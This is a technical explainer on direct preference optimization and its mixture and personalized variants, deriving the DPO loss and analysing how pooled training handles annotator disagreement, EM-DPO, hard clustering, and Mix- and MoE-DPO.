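# Mixture and personalized variants of direct preference optimization

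## What DPO assumes and what happens when annotators disagree

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgments of its output. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training makes responses like the marked ones more probable. Standard DPO treats all these judgments as if one person had made them. Mixture and personalized variants drop this assumption. Some infer hidden groups of annotators with different tastes, some fit the model to the individual user, and others let someone set the weight given to objectives such as helpfulness or brevity. Disagreement among annotators causes a problem at one identifiable step in the derivation of standard DPO, so the derivation is the easiest way to see what the variants fix.

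### From comparisons to a loss function

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict people's choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with one round of supervised training. Its method matched or beat RLHF at summarization and single-turn dialogue on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

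The data consist of triples: a prompt x, the response y_w that an annotator preferred, and the response y_l that the annotator rejected. To get from choices to numbers, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a reward r(x, y) and sets

P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

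The aim is a policy π(y|x), meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, that earns high reward without straying far from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref. Formally, training should maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation runs over responses that π writes, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

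π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A line of algebra shows why. The objective equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x), the last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

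r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term is now a constant that all responses to a prompt share, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes a difference. The probability of each human choice then depends on the policy alone, and maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the policy's implicit reward, and the difference inside σ is the reward margin. Training on a comparison increases its margin with a gradient proportional to σ(−margin), so a pair the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little further effect.

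### When annotators differ systematically

The Bradley–Terry model allows annotators to disagree at random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions behind it: every response has a single true utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, independently for each comparison. The model cannot represent an annotator who consistently differs from the others in the same direction, such as someone who always wants shorter answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call the underlying assumption preference uniformity: once the prompt and the two responses are known, knowing who judged them does not help predict the preference. They consider this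 reasonable for factuality or safety but much less so for style.

Suppose that 70% of annotators have a reward difference of +2 between two responses, and the other 30% have a difference of −2. Members of the majority choose the first response 88% of the time, and members of the minority choose it 12% of the time. The pooled share is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.65. Pooled DPO, which is ordinary DPO trained on everyone's comparisons together, uses only this share. Its loss is lowest where σ(margin) = 0.65, so the fitted margin is about 0.63. The average of the annotators' reward differences is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. Even with more data of the same kind, the fitted margin would remain about a fifth below this average and would indicate a mild preference, although every annotator has a strong one.

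The error is also larger for the minority. The pooled 65% is 23 percentage points from the majority's true choice rate and 53 points from the minority's. Li and colleagues prove that the smaller of the two groups is always represented worse, and more so as the majority grows. With a 90/10 split in the same example, the minority's gap widens to 69 points.

In this example, pooled DPO ranks the two responses in the same order as their average rewards, but it can also reverse that order. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% favor an option by a reward difference of 1 and 30% oppose it by a difference of M. Each member of the majority votes for the option with probability 0.73, so the majority alone gives it 0.7 × 0.73, or 51%, of all votes, and it wins however large M is. At M = 10, the average reward difference is −2.3, but pooled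 DPO still ranks the option first.

This happens because σ flattens out at both ends. Someone who would pick one response 99 times in 100 produces almost the same data as someone who would pick it 9,999 times in 10,000, although the second person's reward gap between the responses is twice as large. Aouad and colleagues show that when rewards are linear in a response's features and feature differences are normally distributed, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the annotators' preferences. Each annotator's weight is the average variance of their choices, so the most decided annotators have the least influence.

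*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case with clearer stakes. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. It is less obvious that strong preferences should always get their full weight, and the same paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

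### Why one reward function cannot fit the mixture

With only two responses, a Bradley–Terry model can match any pooled preference share exactly, though its reward difference may not equal the annotators' average. With three, an exact match is not always possible, because the model requires the log-odds of preferring c to a to equal the log-odds of preferring c to b plus those of preferring b to a.

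In an extended version of the 70/30 example, the majority gives responses a, b and c rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and the minority gives them 0, −2 and −4. Annotators as a whole choose b over a 65% of the time and c over b 65% of the time, which are log-odds of 0.63 each. In a Bradley–Terry model these log-odds add, so annotators would choose c over a with log-odds of 1.26, or 78% of the time. The actual share is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 69%, so no single reward function can produce all three shares. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit sets the rewards of neighboring responses 0.49 apart. It predicts 62% for neighboring responses, which is too low, and 73% for c over a, which is too high.

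A mixture of Bradley–Terry models can fall outside the Bradley–Terry family even when all annotators rank the responses identically. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this using two types of annotators with rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), who differ only in how strongly they prefer the last response. The example also limits a lemma of Li and colleagues that the fitted probability for a pair equals its share of the votes. The lemma holds for pairs that share no responses with other pairs, but it can fail when several pairs overlap.

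### The ranking follows the Borda count

The compromise that pooled training reaches has a name in voting theory. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to mixed data ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, the average probability that an alternative beats another one. Shirali and colleagues carried the result over to DPO. Let D be the distribution from which the developers drew the responses in the dataset. The Borda count of a response y is then

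B(y) = Σ D(y′) · P(y beats y′),

with the sum over all responses y′ and P taken over a randomly chosen annotator.

The proof is short. Write r̂ for the implicit reward of the trained policy. At the minimum of the loss the derivative is zero, which requires

Σ D(y′) · σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = B(y)

for every response y. The left side is one and the same increasing function of r̂(y), whichever response y is, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward.

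In the theorem, Borda count determines the order of the ratio π/π_ref, not of π itself, so a response that the reference policy almost never writes can stay rare even if it has the highest Borda count. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit any reward. In real alignment datasets, as Sun and colleagues point out, a response usually appears in only one comparison. The network then learns how that response compares with the alternatives by generalizing across similar responses, so the Borda ranking is better read as a tendency of pooled training than as a prediction for each prompt.

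If everyone shares one reward function, none of this does any harm, because Borda count and reward rank responses in the same order. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the optimum can then be the same however developers sample the responses, but they call this invariance fragile because it rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average utility when people disagree, provided that individual deviations from the average are independent across responses and identically distributed, and that a mild further condition holds. The two rankings can differ when people disagree more about some responses than about others, or when their disagreements about different responses are related.

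In that case, the choice of alternatives affects the result. Shirali and colleagues construct an example with two equally common annotator types and three responses, X, Y and Z. Type A gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so Y should rank highest, and Z is neither type's favorite. If X and Y are equally common in the dataset and Z makes up 2% of the sampled responses, pooled DPO ranks Y highest. If Z makes up 4%, it ranks X highest, although the annotators' preferences are the same. X and Y nearly tie in direct comparisons, but X beats Z 57% of the time and Y beats Z only 52% of the time, so a small increase in Z's share is enough to reverse the order, even with unlimited data.

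*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this behavior to older criticisms of Borda voting, including that it can fail to choose an option that beats every other option head to head.

### A medium-length summary that few people want

Another example from Shirali and colleagues concerns summary length. Three types of annotator are equally common. Type A strongly favors long summaries, type B strongly favors short ones, and type C slightly favors medium ones. The Borda counts below assume that the three lengths are equally common in the data.

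| Length | Reward, type A | Reward, type B | Reward, type C | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.502 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.499 |

Medium length has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, so pooled DPO ranks it first. A medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each other length, a reward margin of about 0.013. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes all three lengths equally often, the trained policy would produce medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32% of the time. A policy that maximized average reward under the same penalty would write medium summaries about 2% of the time and split the rest evenly between short and long. Pooled DPO shifts toward a mediocre compromise in this example, but the larger loss is that two strong and opposite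 tastes cancel, so training barely changes the policy.

### How often the ranking goes wrong

Constructed examples show what can happen but not how common it is. For evidence from real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party as three types, and estimated each group's rewards from its members' answers. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When alternatives are sampled evenly, the Borda count ranks "not too likely" first, although every group ranks it second or third. The answer with the highest average reward is "not at all likely".

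Changing how alternatives are sampled could reorder the Borda ranking on 306 of 1,519 questions (20%) and change the winner on 136. For half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers is enough. The Borda and average-reward rankings agreed on most questions, though, possibly because the groups gave similar answers. Survey answers also differ greatly from chatbot responses, so the 20% does not estimate how often a deployed model goes wrong.

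DPO can do considerably worse in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(k × the utility difference), so choices follow utility more closely when k is larger. In their setup DPO is equivalent to RLHF, and without the KL constraint both reduce to Borda voting, whose distortion is at least about k when k is large. They also proved an upper bound of order k². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) tightens it to k(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)), regardless of how pairs are sampled. For k = 5, where a person facing the largest possible utility difference chooses the response with higher utility 99% of the time, the bound is about 5.07,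 so Borda voting achieves at least 19.7% of the best average utility.

That guarantee no longer holds when the policy is constrained to stay near its reference. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF and DPO can then grow exponentially in k, and that it has no bound in terms of k if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. These results use extreme populations chosen to make the method fail, but they rule out any general guarantee that pooled DPO serves users well on average.

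### Three remedies and the data they need

Pooling comparisons discards the record of which annotator made each judgment, and no algorithm can in general recover even the annotators' average reward from anonymous comparisons. Developers who must serve everyone with one policy can correct the training loss if they have some information about the annotators. The other remedies let the output vary between users and differ mainly in what developers have to record.

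One approach is to infer latent types, unobserved groups of annotators who share a reward function. Training estimates which group each annotator probably belongs to and fits a policy for each group. Nobody has to label the groups, but the dataset should link several comparisons to the same annotator, if only by an anonymous number, because a single choice provides very little information about a person. Shirali and colleagues suggest that types might be identifiable from fully anonymous data under stronger assumptions. A new user still has to be matched to a type before the system can use the right policy.

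Conditioning on the user removes the need for a small set of groups. A single policy π(y|x, c) receives the prompt x and information c about the person, such as a learned user embedding (a set of numbers that represents one user), a written profile or a record of past choices. Li and colleagues label every comparison with a user identifier and, where available, text about the user. This remedy requires the most data about each person, either enough comparisons to learn their tastes or a description that predicts them. For a new user with neither, the policy can only give a generic answer.

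The remaining remedy is to condition on objective weights, which are numbers that sum to one and set how much each objective counts. It suits disagreement that comes from the task rather than the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4% of these prompts, compared with 25% for a model trained on both halves. Conditioning on weights requires comparisons or ratings labeled by objective, though not by annotator, and someone has to supply the weights when the model is in use. Developers must also name the objectives in advance, and Li and colleagues object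 that listing everything users care about is often impractical.

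## Learning hidden annotator types with expectation-maximization

Developers start out knowing neither which annotators share a reward function nor what policy suits each type of annotator. If they knew the types, they could run ordinary DPO on each type's comparisons. If they had a good policy for each type, they could infer an annotator's type from which policy best predicts that person's choices. Expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure from 1977, handles this circular problem by alternating between the two steps until the results stop changing much.

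*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used EM to learn a mixture of reward models, but still needed reinforcement learning to train a language model on those rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) introduced EM-DPO, which builds EM into DPO so that a single procedure learns both the types and their policies. The version published in 2026 also proves that rankings of three or more responses can reveal types that two-way comparisons leave ambiguous. In the voting terms of *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, such mixtures replace a single-winner election with a multi-winner one.

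### What EM-DPO assumes

EM-DPO assumes K latent types of annotator, where type k makes up a share η_k of the annotators. Each annotator has the same type in all of their comparisons. Within each type, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and an annotator's choices are independent of one another. DPO can then replace rewards with policies separately for each type. If annotator i belongs to type k, their choice in their j-th comparison has probability p_k(i, j), which is σ applied to the reward margin under that type's policy π_k.

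Nobody observes the type, so the likelihood of an annotator's whole record is an average over the types. Training should maximize the logarithm of that average, summed over annotators:

ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_k η_k Π_j p_k(i, j).

With K = 1 this is the ordinary DPO objective. With more types, the product ties together all the choices of one person.

The other main assumption is that prompts are independent of annotator type. This holds if developers assign prompts at random, and it lets the probability of the prompts cancel from the calculations. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail when a company matches prompts to annotators' skills. Suppose type 1 annotators receive medical prompts twice as often as type 2 annotators. Each medical prompt an annotator receives then doubles the odds that the annotator is type 1, even before the annotator has judged anything, but EM-DPO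 does not use this evidence. The method also assumes that annotators report their preferences honestly.

### The E-step: inferring each annotator's type

Each round starts with the current policies and shares. The E-step (for "expectation") uses Bayes' rule to compute the responsibility γ_ik, the probability that annotator i belongs to type k:

γ_ik = η_k Π_j p_k(i, j) / Σ_l η_l Π_j p_l(i, j).

For example, an annotator might label three comparisons and belong to one of two equally common types. The type 1 policy gives the annotator's choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the type 2 policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3.

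| Comparisons used | Likelihood under type 1 | Likelihood under type 2 | Responsibility of type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.060 | 0.89 |

The first choice is twice as likely under type 1, the second 1.4 times as likely and the third 3 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of 8.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. The responsibility also depends on the prior shares. If only 10% of annotators belonged to type 1, the same three choices would give a responsibility of 0.48, so the algorithm needs more evidence to assign someone to a rare type.

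A long record of comparisons can identify an annotator's type even when each choice is weak evidence. If each choice favored the right type by a factor of 1.2 on average, 32 comparisons would give odds of more than 300 to 1. With one or two comparisons per person, most responsibilities stay far from 0 and 1.

### The M-step: weighted DPO for each type

The M-step (for "maximization") updates the shares and the policies. The new share of a type is its average responsibility, η_k = (1/n) Σ_i γ_ik for n annotators. The new policies maximize

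Σ_i Σ_k γ_ik Σ_j log p_k(i, j).

If the types have separate parameters, this splits into K ordinary DPO problems, with each comparison weighted by its annotator's responsibility for the corresponding type. The example annotator's comparisons get weight 0.89 for the first policy and 0.11 for the second.

The two policies' responses differ less than those weights suggest because, as in ordinary DPO, the push from a comparison is also proportional to one minus its predicted probability. For the first policy, the three comparisons give a total push of 0.89 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1), or about 0.54. For the second, it is 0.11 × (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.7), or about 0.19. An annotator who probably belongs to type 1 still pushes the type 2 policy noticeably toward their own preferences until the evidence about their type is nearly conclusive.

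Alternating the two steps cannot make the fit worse. Because the logarithm is concave, any responsibilities that sum to one for each annotator satisfy

ℓ ≥ Σ_i Σ_k γ_ik log( η_k Π_j p_k(i, j) / γ_ik ).

The E-step's values make the two sides equal. The M-step then raises the right side, and ℓ must rise at least as much. For a language model, the M-step is a limited amount of gradient training rather than an exact maximization, so ℓ is guaranteed to rise only in rounds where that training improves the weighted objective. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five rounds, with one pass through the data in each.

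### Where the search starts

EM-DPO can't separate the types if all of their policies start from the reference policy, the natural starting point in DPO. All K policies would assign every choice a probability of 0.5, each type would have a responsibility of 1/K for every annotator, and the M-step would give each policy the same update. The policies would stay identical in every later round, and EM-DPO would return K copies of the pooled DPO policy.

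The starting policies therefore have to differ, and Chidambaram and colleagues use K-means to form the initial groups. K-means sorts points into K clusters so that each point lies nearest the average of its own cluster. They also use K-means without EM in a baseline called Cluster-DPO, which represents each annotator by the average embedding of the texts that person preferred and trains a separate DPO policy for each cluster. This average partly reflects which responses the annotator happened to see, and it ignores the rejected ones. EM can correct a poor initial grouping because it uses both responses in every pair. However, the baseline has only two clusters, so comparing it with a four-cluster EM version does not isolate the effect of the EM rounds.

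A better start does not guarantee the best solution. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) proves, for a related family of DPO mixtures, that variational EM converges to a stationary point, where neither step changes the estimates. Such a point can be a local optimum in which one policy covers two real types while two others split a third. Mixture modelers usually guard against this by running the procedure from several starts and keeping the result with the highest likelihood, but with language models each run takes a lot of compute.

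### How many types, and what they cost

The number of annotator types, K, has to be set in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues tune it on a validation set with extensive preference data from a small, diverse group of users. In their two language-model experiments, reward margins peaked at K = 4 or rose only slightly beyond it, while accuracy showed no trend. They chose K = 4 for both. One of the simulated populations contained four groups but the other contained three, so K is better treated as a tuning parameter than as a count of the annotator groups in the data.

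Memory grows in proportion to K, and computing time grows at least that fast, because more types may also need more rounds. The language-model experiments used Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one copy takes roughly 14 gigabytes and four take 56, not counting the extra memory needed for training. One DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. At that rate, training four policies one after another for five rounds would take about five hours.

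Sharing some parameters between types reduces memory use, but the M-step no longer splits into separate problems, so the policies have to train together. Sharing can also help small types. A type with 10% of the annotators has only about a tenth of the data, but much of what makes a response good is common to everyone and can be learned from all the annotators. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, take sharing further in their reward models. They learn one representation of responses from all annotators, and a cluster's reward is a weighted sum of that representation's features.

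### Hard clustering

Park and colleagues also assign annotators differently, placing each one wholly in the cluster that gives their choices the highest likelihood, without accounting for uncertainty or cluster size. ClusterDPO, their DPO version, trains K initial policies on the data of K randomly chosen annotators and assigns the other annotators at random. In each round it draws K annotators, moves each one to the policy that best predicts their choices, and takes a few gradient steps on their data. A final pass assigns every annotator.

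Hard assignment takes less compute, since each comparison trains one policy instead of K, but it ignores uncertainty about the annotator's type. In the worked example, it would place the annotator in type 1 after the first comparison, when there was still a one-in-three chance that this was wrong. It also exaggerates the differences between clusters. Suppose two types of annotators favor opposite responses 80% of the time, and every annotator judges the same pair once, with half choosing each response. Hard clustering sorts people by their answer, so each cluster looks unanimous and its policy learns a preference far stronger than any annotator has. Soft EM that started at 80% would stay there, but it would also stay at 70% or 90% if it started there, because the data fit all these values equally well.

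Chidambaram and colleagues argue that soft clustering has stronger theoretical guarantees than hard clustering. In practice, the choice should matter most when each annotator supplies few comparisons. With dozens per annotator, the responsibilities are usually so close to 0 or 1 that the two methods train on nearly the same weights.

Park and colleagues give their own guarantee for the reward-model version of their method, bounding the total reward that annotators lose compared with policies made for them individually. One part of the bound grows with the number of clusters, because more has to be estimated from the same data. Another part measures how much annotators differ from the rest of their cluster, and it shrinks as clusters are added. The estimation part falls only with the inverse fourth root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons.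 The bound is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

### Disagreement as taste or as error

*RE-PO* (2025) also uses EM, but it assumes there is one true preference and treats departures from it as mistakes rather than as evidence of different annotator types. The hidden variable is whether a label is correct, and the method estimates each annotator's reliability as the average probability that their labels are correct.

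A method that estimates each annotator's reliability treats a minority taste very differently from EM-DPO, which would take it as a sign of another type. Suppose the model gives each choice of a minority annotator a probability of 12%, and the annotator's reliability starts at 0.7. The probability that a given label is correct is then 0.12 × 0.7 / (0.12 × 0.7 + 0.88 × 0.3), or 0.24, which becomes the new reliability. Another round with the same model lowers it to 0.04. The annotator's choices then count almost entirely as evidence for the responses they rejected.

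EM-DPO has the reverse weakness, in that one of its K types can fill up with careless annotators. This can happen because an annotator who clicks at random picks each response with probability 0.5, which is what an untrained copy of the reference policy predicts. With either algorithm, the fit alone doesn't show whether a group of dissenters has different values or isn't paying attention.

### Results with simulated annotators

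Chidambaram and colleagues first tried EM-DPO on a toy problem without a language model. They simulated 200 annotators of three types, each type with its own favorite among three responses, and gave every annotator ten comparisons. The random draw put 53.5%, 33.5% and 13% of the annotators in the three types, and the estimated shares converged to exactly those values. DPO trained on the pooled data fitted only the largest type. The favorite's reward exceeded the others' by 15 on average, so annotators almost never rejected their type's favorite. Real preferences are much harder to separate.

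The larger test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national polling results on politics, religion, economics and related subjects. The four hidden types were Britain (15% of the simulated annotators), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Each annotator answered 32 questions with responses sampled from their country's poll results, and the rejected response to each question was another option chosen at random. Training used 1,500 annotators and testing used 400.

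These data suit the method unusually well. If shares p_a and p_b of a country chose options a and b, then a is preferred to b with probability p_a/(p_a + p_b). This is a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards are the logarithms of the shares, so EM-DPO's assumptions hold by construction. A simulated Mexican who gives a religious answer to one question is also no more likely than other simulated Mexicans to give one to the next. Real people's answers are correlated across questions, and divisions within a country may be as large as those between countries.

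The results were mixed. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which a policy's implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer. For Britain, the smallest group, it rose from 0.681 under pooled DPO to 0.710 under EM-DPO, but for Indonesia it fell from 0.732 to 0.715. Reward margins increased much more than accuracy. A margin can grow on a question that pooled DPO already gets right, whereas accuracy improves only when the margin changes sign, which requires a country to prefer a different answer from the pooled population. On questions where the four countries agree, splitting the data doesn't improve accuracy in this way and leaves each policy with fewer examples, which may explain Indonesia's drop.

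Even a perfect policy could not reach an accuracy of 1, because the simulated answers are random. One question was about using the army against drug traffickers, which 84% of Mexicans supported and 13% opposed, with 3% giving no opinion. A policy fitted exactly to these shares would predict 90.5% of the resulting preferences, and the percentage would be lower on questions that divide a country more evenly.

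The changes in accuracy are also within the likely noise. The evaluation was set to use 256 examples, and an accuracy of 0.7 on that many examples has a standard error of almost 0.03. Britain's gain amounts to about seven examples and Indonesia's loss to about four.

The scoring also favors EM-DPO. Each country's figure comes from the learned policy that performs best for that country, chosen after the fact. If four policies were equally good and made independent errors, picking the best of them on 256 examples would add about 0.03 by luck, which is as much as Britain gained. Policies trained from the same model probably share many errors, which would make the true inflation smaller, but pooled DPO has only one policy, so its score isn't inflated this way at all. A deployed system would have to choose a policy from the user's own comparisons, by running the E-step with the final policies.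 A fairer test could use some of each test annotator's 32 answers to choose a policy and the rest to score it.

The test questions also don't show how the policies handle new subjects. Chidambaram and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten rephrasings of every question, then trained on eight of the eleven versions and kept three for validation and testing. A policy can therefore do well by reproducing a country's answer to a question that appeared in training with different wording.

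### Opposite personalities

The second language-model experiment used the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), whose 990 phrases each score −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. An annotator's reward for a phrase is its score times the weight the annotator gives that trait.

| Personality | Share of annotators | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
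| P1 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.5 |
| P2 | 30% | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| P3 | 40% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

P1 and P2 are exact opposites and equally common, so their preferences cancel in pooled two-way data. If two phrases score +1 and −1 on openness, P1 chooses the first 99.8% of the time, P2 chooses it 0.2% of the time and P3 is indifferent, so the first phrase's pooled share is exactly 50%. Pooled DPO can learn P3's tastes from such data but nothing about what the other 60% of annotators want.

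Separating the types is difficult too, because each simulated annotator made only one choice. Suppose the policies were already perfect and an annotator chose the phrase that scores +1 on openness over the one that scores −1. The E-step would almost rule out P2, but it would assign responsibilities of 0.60 to P1 and 0.40 to P3, since an indifferent person picks that phrase half the time. Although individual annotators are hard to place, the types can still emerge from many annotators if the choices are rich enough, which is why the experiment also included choices among three phrases.

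### Results with real annotators

Tests on real people have so far involved few annotators, and have used reward models rather than DPO policies. Park and colleagues took the five annotators with the most comparisons in a dataset of Reddit post summaries, used 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for validation, and sorted the annotators into two clusters. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, clustered rewards predicted held-out choices significantly better than a pooled reward, provided that the upper layers of the language model could adapt as well as the final layer. Five people with thousands of judgments each are close to the ideal case for clustering, and so small a sample gives little evidence of how many types a large population contains.

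In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) worked with 21 annotators from the same dataset and a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model. They learned an embedding for each annotator, split the annotators into two groups by similarity and trained a reward model for each group. The pooled model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the group models. Guessing would give 50%, so the pooled model had learned very little, and the group models improved on it by 1.1 and 0.6 points.

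The groups may not be real. When the embeddings had eight numbers, the most similar pair of annotators had a cosine similarity of 0.80 (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, with a maximum of 1). Among 21 random vectors of that length, about one of the 210 pairs would reach 0.80 by chance. With 16 numbers, the pairs that Shashidhar and colleagues list as most similar were entirely different, although stable types should persist when the embedding length changes.

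## Mixtures that assign each comparison or prompt to an expert

EM-DPO requires data that identifies which comparisons came from the same annotator, and many preference datasets lack this information. *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, published by researchers at Stony Brook University and Bloomberg in October 2025, presents two methods that do not need it. Both train K policies, called experts, and treat the expert as a hidden variable for each comparison rather than for each annotator. Mix-DPO gives the experts the same weights for every prompt. In MoE-DPO ("mixture of experts"), a small gating network takes the prompt as input and sets the weights.

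### A hidden expert for every comparison

Let w_k(x) be the weight of expert k for prompt x, with weights that sum to one, and let σ_k be the Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice under that expert's reward r_k. The likelihood of a comparison is then a mixture of Bradley–Terry models:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) σ_k(x, y_w, y_l).

EM-DPO multiplies the probabilities of all of one annotator's choices before averaging over the types, whereas Mix-DPO averages over the types separately for each comparison and so ignores which choices came from the same person. In the earlier worked example, an annotator's three choices together gave type 1 a responsibility of 0.89. Mix-DPO would compute a separate responsibility for each choice (0.67, 0.58 and 0.75), and more choices from the same annotator would add no evidence about which type produced any of these three.

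Assigning each comparison or prompt to an expert works well when disagreement depends on the task, such as when people want brevity in a factual answer and detail in an essay. It works much less well for stable personal tastes, and it limits what researchers can learn from the data about groups of people.

### The lower bound

As in EM-DPO, training raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, here for one comparison at a time. For any probabilities q_k that sum to one,

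log P(y_w beats y_l | x) ≥ Σ_k q_k log σ_k − KL(q ‖ w).

The right side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It is lower than the left side by the KL divergence between q and the exact responsibilities, w_k σ_k / Σ_j w_j σ_j, so the bound is tight when q equals them. Suppose two equally weighted experts assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to a choice. The log-likelihood is log 0.6, or −0.51. Splitting q evenly gives a bound of −0.65, while the exact responsibilities, 0.75 and 0.25, give −0.51. Because the exact responsibilities are easy to compute, the basic method is ordinary EM run on small batches of data, although it is called variational.

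With the responsibilities held fixed, the bound again splits into a separate weighted prediction loss for each expert.

### An error in the closed-form optimum

To replace rewards with policies, as DPO does, the mixture version first combines the experts' rewards into one,

r(x, y) = log Σ_k w_k(x) exp(r_k(x, y)),

and then maximizes the expected value of r under the mixture policy, minus a KL penalty for each expert. To split this objective between experts, *Mix- and MoE-DPO* defines a corrected reward,

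r̃_k = r_k − log(s_k / w_k), where s_k = w_k exp(r_k) / Σ_j w_j exp(r_j).

The theorem on the optimal policy has the uncorrected r_k in the exponent but the corrected r̃_k in the normalizer, so the resulting probabilities need not sum to one. The proof has r̃_k in both places, which correctly solves the stated objective.

The correction has a large consequence. Since s_k/w_k equals exp(r_k)/exp(r), the corrected reward is r_k − (r_k − r), which is just r. With two equally weighted experts that give a response rewards of 2 and 0, both corrected rewards are 1.43. The optimum is therefore

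π_k*(y|x) = π_ref(k)(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_k(x),

and all experts that share a reference policy share an optimal policy, however much their own rewards differ. The objective values a response by r regardless of which expert wrote it, so no expert has a reason to specialize.

The loss for each expert inherits the problem. If m_k is the reward margin of expert k's policy, the loss is

L_k = −E[ q_k log σ( m_k + log s_k(x, y_w) − log s_k(x, y_l) ) ].

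The two added terms can account for all the differences between the experts' rewards, leaving the policies identical. Training recomputes the rewards from the policies after each update, and it can converge only when every expert's implicit reward matches r, up to a term that depends on the prompt. Lasting differences between experts with the same reference would have to come from stopping early, limited capacity or code that doesn't follow the formulas.

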